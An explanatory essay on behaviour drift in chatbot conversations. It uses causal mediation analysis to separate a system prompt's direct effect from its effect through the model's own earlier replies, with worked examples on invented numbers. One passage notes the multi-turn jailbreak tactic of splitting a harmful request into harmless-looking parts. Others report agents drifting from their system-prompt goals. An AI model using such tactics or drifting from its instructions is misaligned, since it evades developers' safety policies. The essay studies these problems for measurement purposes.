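# Separating the effect of instructions from the effect of a model's own earlier replies in behaviour drift

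## How instructions and a model's own words both shape later replies

Behaviour drift is a change, over the course of a conversation, in how closely a language model's behaviour matches its initial instructions. These instructions are usually in a system prompt, a text that a developer places before the conversation. The prompt can affect a late reply directly, because the model still reads it when writing that reply, and indirectly, because the model also reads its own earlier replies, which the prompt helped shape. Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method, separates a treatment's direct effect from the effect it has through something else it changes.

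*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model's earlier reply shaped a later one. A user plotting a table of data in Python asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a function that used UMAP, a method for showing data with many columns on a flat plot. The model wrote the function and set its distance measure to "jaccard", which suits columns of zeros and ones. Later the user wrote "Use TSNE instead", referring to t-SNE, another method for the same job. The model wrote t-SNE code and kept the Jaccard setting. When the researchers replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder and left the user's messages intact, the model wrote code without the Jaccard setting.

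Huang and colleagues count the first version as a bug and the second as correct because, they say, Jaccard is incompatible with the t-SNE solver in the Python library scikit-learn. They may be wrong about this. According to the scikit-learn documentation page *TSNE*, the setting accepts any distance measure from a standard list in the companion library SciPy, which includes Jaccard. The "correct" code also uses an outdated parameter name, n_iter, which scikit-learn had already changed to max_iter in version 1.5. But the carry-over doesn't depend on who is right about the bug. A single pair of outputs could differ by chance, though Huang and colleagues found harmful carry-over of some kind in about 14% of the GPT-5.2 replies they checked.

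### How a reply becomes input

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Token *k* of a reply comes from the distribution p(y_k | c, y_1, …, y_{k−1}), where c is everything that precedes the reply. OpenAI lets developers see the logarithm of each chosen token's probability.

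Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, has an example that stops the process after one step. The request asks for the Latin for "ant", offers three lettered options, supplies the beginning of an answer up to an opening bracket, and caps the output at one token. Claude Opus 4.5 returns "C". It has continued a sentence that somebody else began on its behalf. (Anthropic's newer models reject a half-written answer like this one, but they still accept complete earlier replies from any author.)

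A model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with the role of its source. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The assistant is the model. OpenAI separates its own instructions (system) from those of the application's builder (developer), but the everyday term "system prompt" covers both. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it.

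By default, Anthropic's interface keeps no memory between requests. To get the tenth reply, an application sends the system prompt, the first nine user messages, the model's nine replies and the tenth user message, and the model works from that text. Its ninth reply is therefore part of c. In an agent, a model that acts through software tools, this process can repeat without new user messages. The model issues a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the list as a tool message, and the model runs again. The model's history then includes its reasoning and actions as well as its replies.

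The application supplies the conversation history, so it can also supply a false one. Anthropic tells developers they may write the earlier assistant messages themselves, and OpenAI allows this too. Researchers rely on this when they edit a transcript and let the model continue from it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives assistant messages its lowest rank, "No Authority", so a model should not treat its earlier replies as instructions or let them influence how it interprets higher-level principles. OpenAI aims to train this behaviour into its models, but concedes that its production models do not yet fully meet the document's standards. The generation step contains no such rule. It processes tokens from earlier replies along with tokens from the system prompt, and experiments are needed to find out how much weight each gets.

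### Kinds of drift and their candidate causes

Persona drift is the tendency of models to "gradually move from their provider-specified personality" during an interaction (*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, 2026). In agents, the corresponding problem is goal drift, which *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) defines as behaviour that diverges, over a long context, from what the system prompt specifies. A multi-turn jailbreak is a series of messages that leads a model to give a harmful answer it would have refused if asked outright. One tactic, described in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), is to split the request into parts that look harmless.

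Jailbreaks fit the pattern a little awkwardly, because the safety policy they evade may come mostly from the model's training, with little of it written in the system prompt. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that maintains AI tests, defines a jailbreak as evasion of a safety policy and measures it by comparing the model's response to a plain hazardous request with its response to a reworked version. The same question about the model's own history still applies: does the model give way because of what the user has just written, or because of what it has already agreed to?

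The simplest explanation of drift is that the system prompt loses influence as the text after it grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) attributes one version of this explanation to Li and colleagues, who suggested in 2024 that the model's attention to the prompt decays. Early instructions can also be removed entirely. When a ChatGPT conversation grows longer than the model can process, OpenAI keeps the newest and most relevant material and cuts the rest, and the user may not know what was cut.

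Imitation is a rival explanation for drift. If a transcript shows the assistant answering thirty times in a certain manner, a system that continues text is likely to continue in that manner. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) calls this pattern-matching and compares it with distance from the prompt, measured in tokens, as an explanation for drift. Imitation may affect even strong models. In the simulated stock trading of *Inherited Goal Drift*, recent agents kept to their goal under pressure, but often drifted when they inherited the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

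The pull may also come from what users write or tools return. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had one model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of several kinds of topic. When the simulated user worked through emotional troubles or wanted to discuss AI self-awareness, the other model's internal activity moved far from its usual assistant pattern. Coding and writing moved it only slightly. The model under test had no system prompt, so a fading system prompt cannot explain the drift. Imitation of its own earlier replies could explain at least part of it, because a model's replies differ between a therapy chat and a coding chat about as much as the user's messages do. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests that sycophancy, a tendency to please the user, may also contribute.

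### The causal graph

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to something it affects. The basic graph for drift has three variables: the system prompt X, the model's own earlier replies M, and its later behaviour Y. Arrows run from X to Y, from X to M, and from M to Y. For example, if the prompt includes the instruction "keep it short", the twentieth answer may be short because of that instruction, because of the nineteen short answers before it, or both. M is a mediator, which is a variable that the treatment (X) changes and that in turn changes the outcome (Y).

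User messages should be treated as a separate factor, because they influence the model's replies throughout a conversation and are influenced by them in turn. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, gives a conceptual account of this loop, without measurements. In Yao's account, each reply contains guesses about what the user wants. Those guesses stay in the context, where the user's approval or correction adjusts them and the model bases its next guesses on them. The model gradually responds more to the accumulated history than to the current message. Yao's example is a tired user who repeatedly refuses to finish a report, while the assistant treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to finish it.

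Standard causal graphs cannot contain loops, so a conversation has to be drawn as a sequence in time: system prompt, first user message, first reply, second user message, second reply and so on. Each reply has arrows from the system prompt and from all the text before it. Each user message has arrows from earlier messages and replies, but normally none from the system prompt, which the user often cannot see. The prompt can still affect what the user writes by changing the replies the user sees. User messages after the first are therefore mediators too, and an experimenter who lets them vary will measure a different effect from one who holds them fixed.

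Each explanation of drift corresponds to a different part of the diagram. A fading prompt is a weakening of the arrow from X to Y, imitation is the arrow from M to Y, and outside pull acts through the arrows from user messages. An arrow from M to Y does not by itself mean that the prompt is acting through the history. If a model makes a chance slip at turn 3 and copies it from then on, the drift comes from the model's own history, not from the prompt. In the UMAP case, too, the model copied a choice it had made for one particular request.

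### Why early and late turns are hard to compare

Scoring a model's behaviour at turn 1 and again at turn 40 can show that the behaviour changed, but not why. Suppose that user messages average 50 tokens and replies average 250. When the model starts its fortieth reply, the earlier exchanges after the system prompt total 11,700 tokens, with 1,950 from the user and 9,750 from the model. At turn 1, all three figures were zero. A fading system prompt, pull from the user's messages and imitation of the model's own earlier replies would each predict a decline between the two turns. Scoring the turns in between doesn't help much, because the three token counts rise together throughout.

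Repeating a question at different points keeps the latest message the same while the preceding text changes. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), Meta's open model LLaMA-3.1-Instruct gave conflicting answers to some questions that came up more than once across 100 conversations, more often in conversations that stayed on one topic. The preceding text evidently affected the answers, but it contained the user's words as well as the model's.

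Long agent sessions raise the same difficulty. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured persona drift in 23 models from 10 organisations, using records of long coding sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long. Some models drifted considerably. However, the models were reading transcripts they had not written, and the researchers note that drift from a model's own text remains untested for all 23. The results therefore cannot show that models copy their own words, though the models may well have copied the text in the assistant's turns.

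Drift does not always grow with the number of turns. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far a model diverged from a reference model at each turn, and found that the divergence fluctuated around a bounded level. It models this with the equation D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t, where D_t is the divergence at turn t, g_t is a systematic bias, η_t is bounded noise and δ_t is the effect of corrections such as reminders. The equation can describe a curve that levels off, but it combines all the systematic influences into a single term, g_t.

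A before-and-after comparison can point to the wrong cause, as an incident from February 2026 shows. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes Paul, an always-on personal agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 that received automatic "heartbeat" messages prompting it to check for work. After a run of these messages, the agent stopped answering as Paul and spoke of Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro then saw no failures in 46 trials with the persona in the system prompt on every turn, including a word-for-word replay of the incident. This result counts against the natural guess that the repeated exchanges had displaced the persona.

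The real difference was in the software around the model, which sent the persona only at the start of a session. On every resumed turn, it left the persona out but kept the conversation history. In a logged two-turn session, the system prompt fell from 44,654 characters to 27,478. When the experiment reproduced this omission, 37 of 40 sessions showed at least one kind of failure, compared with none of the 20 sessions that kept the persona. One heartbeat was enough to cause failure in 10 of 10 sessions, and using fifteen did not raise the rate. From the transcript alone, this would have looked like gradual drift caused by repetition. Reruns with the persona prompt in place showed that repetition alone was not enough to cause the failures, and Fraile Navarro then found the cause in the source code of the software that ran the agent.

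### When earlier replies keep behaviour steady

The same experiments show that conversation history can also preserve a persona. Fraile Navarro found no visible loss of identity in 20 sessions where the first turn without the persona prompt followed a conversation with a person that was rich in references to the persona. When that turn followed a single heartbeat exchange instead, 8 of 10 sessions lost the identity. The two histories differed in content and in who was talking, and both included incoming messages as well as the model's replies, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the model's own words alone. The results also come from only one model family and one software set-up.

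*CAPE* (2025), a study of how models answer personality questionnaires, gives a more direct reason to expect a model's earlier replies to steady its behaviour. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered more consistently when it could see the earlier questions and its answers, which seem to have served as worked examples. However, a model can be consistent with its earlier answers and still drift from the prompt. Imitating the first few replies helps to keep the model following the prompt as the prompt's direct influence fades, but only if those replies followed it in the first place. Otherwise, the model repeats its early mistakes.

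Models also vary widely in how often they keep an earlier answer. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 19 models their own first output as context for a second decision. The share of decisions that flipped ranged from 0.01 to 0.85 across models. One plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that training that rewards improved answers leads some models to revise conclusions that others would keep.

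Influences that push behaviour in opposite directions can cancel out. If a prompt's effect weakens over a conversation, but the model's early replies followed the prompt and the model tends to copy them, it may score the same at turn 40 as at turn 1. Its behaviour would look stable until someone cleared the history or a bad reply got into it.

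## Deciding which effect to measure

Good early replies may help maintain a model's behaviour as the system prompt's influence fades. Scoring one conversation at different turns won't reveal this, so a researcher has to compare runs that differ in the system prompt, the model's earlier replies, or both. These comparisons can give quite different numbers for the same model, and the right one depends on what the researcher wants to know.

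Medical statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that statistically adjusting for the mediator, the usual way to separate direct from indirect effects, can give a biased answer, and that randomly assigning the treatment is not enough to separate them. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that don't depend on a linear model, so they also cover cases where the treatment changes how strongly the mediator affects the outcome. These definitions apply to conversations with little change.

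### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let X = 1 mean that the model has the system prompt under study, and X = 0 that it has a comparison prompt (for now, no system prompt at all). M(1) is the history the model produces in a conversation with the prompt, and M(0) is the history it produces in the same conversation without it. Y(x, M(x′)) is a score for the model's later behaviour when it reads prompt x together with the history produced under prompt x′. Histories and scores vary from run to run, so E[…] is the average over many runs.

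The total effect of the prompt is

TE = E[Y(1,M(1))] − E[Y(0,M(0))].

The total effect of a prompt is the difference in late behaviour between two ordinary conversations, one with the prompt from start to finish and one without it. It includes the prompt's influence by every route, including through the model's own earlier replies. This comparison is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a prompt still makes a difference at turn 40.

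Splitting the total takes a third combination, Y(1,M(0)), in which the model reads the prompt but has the history it would have written without it. The natural direct effect is

NDE = E[Y(1,M(0))] − E[Y(0,M(0))].

This is the difference the prompt makes when the history stays as it would have been without the prompt. The natural indirect effect is

NIE = E[Y(1,M(1))] − E[Y(1,M(0))].

The indirect effect is the difference caused by the prompt's change to the history, with the prompt present in both conditions. Adding it to the direct effect cancels the term E[Y(1,M(0))] and leaves the total effect.

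The split can also go through the fourth combination, Y(0,M(1)), in which the model has lost the prompt but kept the history it wrote under it:

NIE = E[Y(0,M(1))] − E[Y(0,M(0))]

NDE = E[Y(1,M(1))] − E[Y(0,M(1))].

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2020) calls the split through Y(1,M(0)) "direct-indirect" and the split through Y(0,M(1)) "indirect-direct". Both add up to the same total effect, but they can divide it differently between the direct and indirect effects.

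Some epidemiologists distrust natural effects because these effects don't correspond to any intervention that someone could carry out. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, give the example of hormone replacement therapy. Women on the therapy are under closer medical supervision, so they have more mammograms, which find more cancers. No policy could give each untreated woman the screening she would have had on the therapy.

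The objection has less force for language models because a researcher can run the same conversation with and without the prompt and then swap the histories. But the result measures a natural effect only under certain assumptions. The mixed combinations also occur in ordinary use. A developer who adds a system prompt forty turns into a conversation gets Y(1,M(0)), and software that drops the prompt but keeps the conversation produces Y(0,M(1)). The second case is roughly what happened to the agent in Fraile Navarro's incident, though that agent lost only the persona part of its system prompt.

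### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A system prompt tells a model to keep its replies under 50 words, and adherence is the share of replies that comply. The user's messages follow a fixed script. At turn 1, adherence is .90 with the prompt and .10 without it. At turn 40, the four combinations score as follows:

| | History from a run with the prompt, M(1) | History from a run without it, M(0) |
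|---|---|---|
| Prompt present at turn 40 | .70 | .45 |
| Prompt absent at turn 40 | .40 | .10 |

The total effect is .70 − .10 = .60. In the direct-indirect split, the direct effect is .45 − .10 = .35 and the indirect effect is .70 − .45 = .25. In the indirect-direct split, the indirect effect is .40 − .10 = .30 and the direct effect is .70 − .40 = .30.

At turn 1 the model had no history, so the whole effect of .80 was direct. By turn 40 the direct effect had fallen by .45, to .35, but the total had fallen by only .20, to .60, because the model's earlier replies now contributed .25. Drift therefore looks mild if only the total effect is measured. The model still keeps most of its replies short, partly because its earlier replies were short. If the same prompt were first given at turn 40, adherence would be .45.

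The two splits disagree because the prompt and the history interact. The prompt-history interaction is

INT = E[Y(1,M(1))] − E[Y(1,M(0))] − E[Y(0,M(1))] + E[Y(0,M(0))].

In the example this contrast is .70 − .45 − .40 + .10 = −.05. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2022) calls it "mediated interaction". It measures how much the prompt's direct effect changes when the history changes from M(0) to M(1). The negative value means that the effects of the prompt and the history partly overlap. A history of short replies adds .30 when the prompt is absent and only .25 when it is present. A positive value would mean that each made the other more effective.

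Drift and a fall in the total effect are different things, although they are equal in this example. Adherence with the prompt fell from .90 to .70 while adherence without it stayed at .10, so the total effect also fell by .20. If adherence with the prompt had stayed at .90, but adherence without it had risen to .30 because the model began matching a terse user's brevity, the total effect would still have fallen by .20 without any drift.

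### Which split to report

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the choice of split depends on what a researcher already assumes. A researcher who assumes that the prompt acts directly, and wants to know whether it also acts through the history, should use the direct-indirect split. One who assumes that the prompt acts partly through the history, and wants to know whether it also acts directly, should use the indirect-direct split. A researcher who assumes neither should report both.

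By this rule, the indirect-direct split is the right one for testing whether the prompt has faded, because it measures the prompt's direct effect with the model's actual history in place. In the example, that effect fell by .50, from .80 to .30, which is slightly more than the drop under the direct-indirect split.

The better-suited figure from each split, .30 for the direct effect and .25 for the indirect effect, is meaningful by itself, but the two are not shares of the total effect. Their sum differs from the total by exactly the interaction, so they add up to .55 rather than .60. Paul, West and colleagues (2024) use such a pair in *Making Reasoning Matter* to study whether models' answers depend on the step-by-step reasoning they write first. The question is the treatment and the reasoning is the mediator. The researchers start from the original question and its original reasoning, change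 one while keeping the other, and record the loss of accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 40.0 percentage points and a direct effect of 22.2, which are likewise not shares of a total.

Pearl measures both effects from the untreated state instead. In the worked example, this gives a direct effect of .35 and an indirect effect of .30, which add up to .65. By Pearl's theorem, the total effect is the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here, the reverse change is removing the prompt while keeping the history it produced, which lowers adherence from .70 to .40, an effect of −.30. The total is therefore .30 − (−.30) = .60.

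A gap of .05 hardly matters, but the interaction can be much larger. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about a drug that activates proteins and then works with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone. Measured from the untreated state, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the drug works. Under the direct-indirect split, the whole effect would count as going through the proteins, while under the indirect-direct split, it would all count as direct. With an interaction that strong, reporting only one split would be seriously misleading.

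### Fixing or replacing the history

The controlled direct effect compares the two prompts after a history m that the researcher has chosen and used in every run:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1,m)] − E[Y(0,m)].

The controlled direct effect measures how the prompt changes behaviour when the model's earlier replies are fixed to a particular history, m, so its value can change with m. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it is measured at the aspirin dose this patient would take if untreated, which is none. The drug's controlled direct effect is positive if the researcher sets the aspirin dose above zero.

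Naimi and colleagues think controlled direct effects may serve public health better, because someone could actually set the mediator to the chosen level. Similarly, developers can clear a conversation or replace the model's replies with a fixed text, and the controlled direct effect measures how much the prompt would affect the model's behaviour afterwards. It does not explain how the prompt produced its total effect in the original conversation.

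A researcher can also keep the prompt and change only the history. The history effect at a fixed prompt is

HE(x; m, m′) = E[Y(x,m)] − E[Y(x,m′)].

This measures whether the model's behaviour depends on which earlier replies it reads. Huang and colleagues' placeholder test was a comparison of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues write that an effect of the mediator with the treatment held constant is "not in any sense an indirect effect of the exposure". They use "indirect effect" only for the effect of a change in the mediator like the one the treatment would have caused. The formula for HE becomes the formula for the natural indirect effect only when the two histories are M(1) and M(0).

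Published papers don't always follow this distinction when they name effects. Paul and colleagues supplied reasoning written by GPT-4 to models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and called the result a "controlled indirect effect". It is a useful measure of how strongly a small model's answer depends on the reasoning it is given. But the small model might never have written that reasoning itself, so the figure may be far from the indirect effect in the model's ordinary use.

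### When history causes drift but carries little of the prompt's effect

In a second invented example, the prompt again asks for replies under 50 words, and adherence at turn 1 is .90 with the prompt and .10 without it. The model starts writing long replies early on with or without the prompt, so the two histories are similar. At turn 40, adherence with the prompt is .50 after the model's own history, M(1), and .45 after M(0). Without the prompt, it is .12 after M(1) and .10 after M(0). If the researcher uses a neutral history instead, in which each earlier reply is just "Acknowledged", adherence with the prompt rises to .80.

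| Effect at turn 40 | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | .60 | .40 |
| Direct effect, direct-indirect split | .35 | .35 |
| Indirect effect, direct-indirect split | .25 | .05 |
| Indirect effect, indirect-direct split | .30 | .02 |
| Direct effect, indirect-direct split | .30 | .38 |
| Prompt-history interaction | −.05 | .03 |

Adherence with the prompt has fallen by .40, from .90 to .50, and the neutral history recovers .30 of that, bringing it to .80. If the .80 is accurate, the model's own history causes three quarters of the drift, but a long row of one-word replies might itself encourage brevity and make that figure too high. Yet the indirect effect is only .05, and it is positive, meaning that adherence is slightly higher with the history from the run with the prompt than with the history from the run without it. The indirect effect includes only what the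 prompt changed in the history. The long replies appear in both histories, so their influence cancels out.

Whether history matters is therefore a separate question from whether the prompt acts through history. A researcher who ran only the four combinations would find an indirect effect of .05 and might wrongly conclude that the model's earlier replies were harmless. If they ran only the neutral history, they would find a recovery of .30 and might wrongly conclude that the prompt was working mainly through those replies. The first example includes no score after a neutral history. Its indirect effect of .25 shows that M(1) is better for adherence than M(0), but not whether clearing the history would help or hurt.

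The four-part split that Gao and colleagues review shows where the missing influence is. It also requires the score without the prompt after a neutral history. Suppose this is .10. The controlled direct effect after a neutral history is then .80 − .10 = .70, while the natural direct effect is .35. Subtracting the first from the second gives the reference interaction, −.35, which is the change in the prompt's effect when the neutral history is replaced by M(0), the history the model would have written without the prompt. The remaining parts are the mediated interaction, .03, and the indirect effect in the prompt's absence, .02. The four parts add up to the total effect, .70 − .35 + .03 + .02 = .40. The long replies therefore halve the prompt's direct effect, and the model would have written them with or without the prompt.

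### Why the proportion mediated misleads

A common summary of a mediation analysis is the proportion mediated, the indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the first example, it is 42% (.25/.60) in the direct-indirect split and 50% in the indirect-direct split. Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues (2021), in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, reviewed 174 epidemiological studies and found that most had not assessed whether the exposure and the mediator interacted. Without that check, a reader can't tell how much the choice of split affects the percentage.

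The figure is worst when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Pearl discusses the classic example of a birth-control pill that is suspected of causing blood clots directly but also prevents some by preventing pregnancies, which can cause clots too. A prompt to ask clarifying questions could have similarly opposed effects. It directly encourages the model to ask questions, but after twenty turns of questions and answers, the model may have little left to ask.

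Suppose the direct effect on the rate of questions is .30 and the indirect effect is −.20. The total is .10, and the proportion mediated (the indirect effect divided by the total) is −200%, which cannot be read as a share. If the direct effect is .20 and the indirect effect is −.30, the total is −.10 and the proportion is 300%, which is positive even though the two effects oppose each other. If they cancel exactly, the total is zero and the proportion is undefined, although the prompt has a strong effect by both routes. When the total is close to zero, a small error in measuring it changes the proportion greatly. With an indirect effect of −.20, measuring the total as .05 instead of .10 changes the proportion from −200% to −400%.

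*manymome*, a paper on the statistics package of the same name, cites evidence that the proportion is unstable unless the sample is large. It also warns that the proportion is meaningless when the effects differ in sign, and the package calculates it only when all the signs agree.

The proportion mediated can mislead in studies of drift even when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. If the direct effect in the first example fell from .35 at turn 40 to .05 at turn 80 while the indirect effect stayed at .25, the proportion would double from 42% to 83%. On a graph, the history would appear to be gaining influence, when only the prompt's influence had changed. In the second example, the proportion is at most 12.5%, which does not reflect the three quarters of the drift that a neutral history removed. It is better to report the direct and indirect effects themselves, each with its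 margin of error.

### Choosing the comparison prompt

All of these effects except the history effect compare the prompt with an alternative, so the result depends on the alternative chosen. Comparing it with no prompt shows what a developer gains by adding the prompt. But removing a system prompt takes away any role, tone and background it supplied as well as the instruction, and it shortens the input.

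Using an opposite prompt for comparison tends to produce histories that differ more, which makes an indirect effect easier to detect, but the result combines the influence of two prompts. For example, a model might write formally 50% of the time with no prompt, 90% when told to be formal and 10% when told to be casual. The difference between the two prompts is 80 percentage points, but the formal prompt adds only 40 points to the model's ordinary behaviour. The indirect effect is also hard to attribute to either prompt, since the model might copy its own casual replies more readily than its formal ones.

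A paraphrase of the original prompt should make almost no difference, so it can serve as a baseline for the other comparisons. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) explains that a baseline is needed because an edit meant to change a single factor in a prompt also changes the words, syntax and statistics of the text. In causal inference, this is called a compound treatment. There are many ways to tell a model to be brief, and if they have different effects, "the effect of asking for brevity" has no single value. This is a problem only when a researcher generalises from one exact text to the instruction it expresses, because the exact text is itself a definite treatment.

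Yang and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can change a model's answers about as often as the change under study. They gave 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient, to the model DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, which could look like evidence of gender bias. Paraphrasing one sentence changed the answer 14.1% of the time, and the two rates were statistically indistinguishable.

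They then revisited a study of medical triage that had reported that patients' gender and writing style affected two Llama models. When they used paraphrase as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all of them for "colorful" language on the smaller model. The method can still detect strong effects. When the researchers swapped the gender and asked the smaller model "Is this patient male?", the answer changed 87% of the time, 84 points more than under paraphrase.

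Repeating the same prompt to measure random variation is not a sufficient check. In the triage data, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect larger than this sampling noise, but only 2 of those 14 exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The size of the edit also matters. On one triage question, paraphrasing changed the smaller model's answers 6% of the time when it altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% of the time when it altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore match each paraphrase to the number of tokens changed by the edit under study. No paraphrase can match the removal of a whole system prompt, but an irrelevant prompt of the same length could serve a similar purpose. Yang and colleagues do something comparable when they add an irrelevant sentence to the start of the question.

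A paraphrase baseline can also be too strict. Rewording may change the meaning slightly, which inflates the baseline and hides real effects, so a result that doesn't exceed the baseline does not prove there is no effect. Yang and colleagues tested single questions rather than conversations. Over forty turns, a difference in wording might fade, or it might change the first reply and persist because the model imitates that reply.

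Yang and colleagues paraphrased each medical question separately, so the quirks of any one wording affected only one question. Drift experiments typically use a single system prompt for every conversation, so its quirks affect all of them. Running more conversations makes the estimate for that wording more precise, but learning how results vary with wording requires testing several. If replacing M(1) with a history from a paraphrased prompt shifted adherence by .04, for instance, the indirect effect of .05 in the second example would be hard to distinguish from an effect of phrasing.

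Wordings with the same total effect may also differ in how much of it is direct and how much is indirect. One brevity prompt might set a word limit, which the model can apply afresh at every turn, and have a direct effect of .50 and an indirect effect of .10, for a total of .60. Another might ask for a "crisp" style, which the model has to make concrete in its first few replies, and have the same total but a direct effect of .20 and an indirect effect of .40. The averages, .35 and .25, would match the first worked example but describe neither prompt, so a researcher should report the split for each wording separately.

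## When rerunning the model identifies the effects

Splitting a prompt's effect into direct and indirect parts requires a score for a mixed combination such as Y(1,M(0)), in which the model has the prompt but reads a history it wrote without the prompt. A conversation that keeps one prompt throughout never produces that combination. Statisticians call an effect identified if unlimited data of the kind a researcher can collect would determine its value. Identifying direct and indirect effects in people requires an assumption that nobody can test, but researchers can often guarantee that it holds for language models through the design of the experiment.

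### The mediation formula

Under that assumption and some milder ones, the average score for any combination of prompt and history is

E[Y(x,M(x′))] = Σ_m E[Y | x, m] P(m | x′).

To apply the formula, a researcher finds the average behaviour with prompt x after each possible history m, then averages these values, weighting each by how often prompt x′ leads to m. In the first worked example, the prompt asked for replies under 50 words. Suppose that every history in that example consists of either mostly short or mostly long replies. Short histories make up 60% of those written with the prompt and 10% of those written without it. With the prompt present at turn 40, adherence is .90 after a short history and .40 after a long one. Then E[Y(1,M(0))] = .10 × .90 + .90 × .40 = .45, which matches the earlier table.

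Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, list four assumptions that together justify the formula. Consistency means that a prompt or history has the same effect whether a researcher imposes it or it arises by itself. Positivity means that every history has some chance of occurring under each prompt. Ignorability means that nothing unmeasured influences both the prompt and what follows it, or both the history and the later behaviour. The controversial assumption is cross-world independence:

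Y(x,m) ⊥ M(x′).

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". How a subject would behave with prompt x after history m must be unrelated to the history that the same subject would have had under x′. Nobody can observe both, because a patient either has an operation or doesn't. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that even ideal experiments leave this gap. One experiment can set the treatment and the mediator and measure the outcome, and another can set only the treatment and measure the mediator, but neither shows how the two results are related in the same person.

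*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives an example of how the assumption could fail. Knee replacement may improve older people's quality of life partly by letting them walk faster. A gene might slow walking in people who don't have the operation and worsen scarring in people who do. People who would walk slowly without surgery would then tend to be less happy with it if they had it, whatever their walking speed. An ordinary trial cannot reveal this connection, because the gene slows walking in one group of patients and worsens scarring in the other.

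Without cross-world independence, the data only narrow the direct effect to a range. Andrews and Didelez give the limits when the treatment, mediator and outcome are all binary. With the numbers above, the mixed score is at least (.90 + .40 − 1) + (.10 + .90 − 1) = .30 and at most .40 + .10 = .50. Subtracting .10, the adherence with neither the prompt nor its history, puts the direct effect between .20 and .40. The mediation formula gives .35.

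Robins and Greenland said that checking the assumption would require a "crossover trial without carryover effects". In such a trial, a person would receive the treatment, return exactly to their earlier state and then go without it. This is rarely possible with people.

### Why a language model is an easier case

A language model can go through a trial of this kind because its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during a conversation. If the interface also keeps no memory between runs, a second run starts from the same state as the first.

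The experimenter first sets the prompt. In ordinary use, developers choose prompts to suit their purposes, so if a company's logs show different behaviour under two prompts, the cause may be a difference in the tasks. Running the same conversations under both prompts removes that problem.

The transcript then records everything that passes from one turn to the next. The reply at turn 40 depends on the text the model reads and on the random draws that pick its tokens. An experimenter can therefore transplant a history by placing it after a different prompt and letting the model continue. This lets the experimenter observe E[Y | x, m] directly. In a human study, researchers have to find people who happened to reach mediator level m, and those people may be unusual in other ways. Transplanting also ensures positivity, because the experimenter can supply 39 short replies in a row even if a model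 with no prompt might never write them.

Finally, the software makes new random draws for the reply at turn 40. They have no connection with the draws that produced the history, so Y(x,m) is independent of M(x′) by construction. (An experimenter could lose this guarantee by giving every request the same random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of draws.)

To estimate E[Y(1,M(0))], a researcher runs the conversation up to turn 39 many times without the prompt, then adds the prompt, generates the next reply in each run and averages the scores. The researcher doesn't need to list all the possible histories, because the runs produce them in the right proportions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimated natural effects in language models, with a hint in the question as the treatment and the model's written reasoning as the mediator. Part of the hint's effect passed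 through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

Identifying the effect of history at a fixed prompt requires fewer assumptions, because the researcher chooses both histories and needs no cross-world assumption. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) measured this effect by replacing models' earlier replies and found that its direction varied from task to task.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids imaginary worlds by splitting a treatment into components that a researcher could set separately. Unlike most drugs, a system prompt can easily be split this way, because the prompt for turns 1 to 39 and the prompt for turn 40 are separate inputs.

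### Inputs the experimenter cannot see

These guarantees fail when something outside the transcript carries information from one turn to another. Many models write reasoning before they answer, and a provider may hide some or all of it. If the provider discards the reasoning after each turn, it can affect later turns only through the visible replies, so the transcript is still complete. If the reasoning stays in the model's context, transplanting only the visible replies leaves out part of the history.

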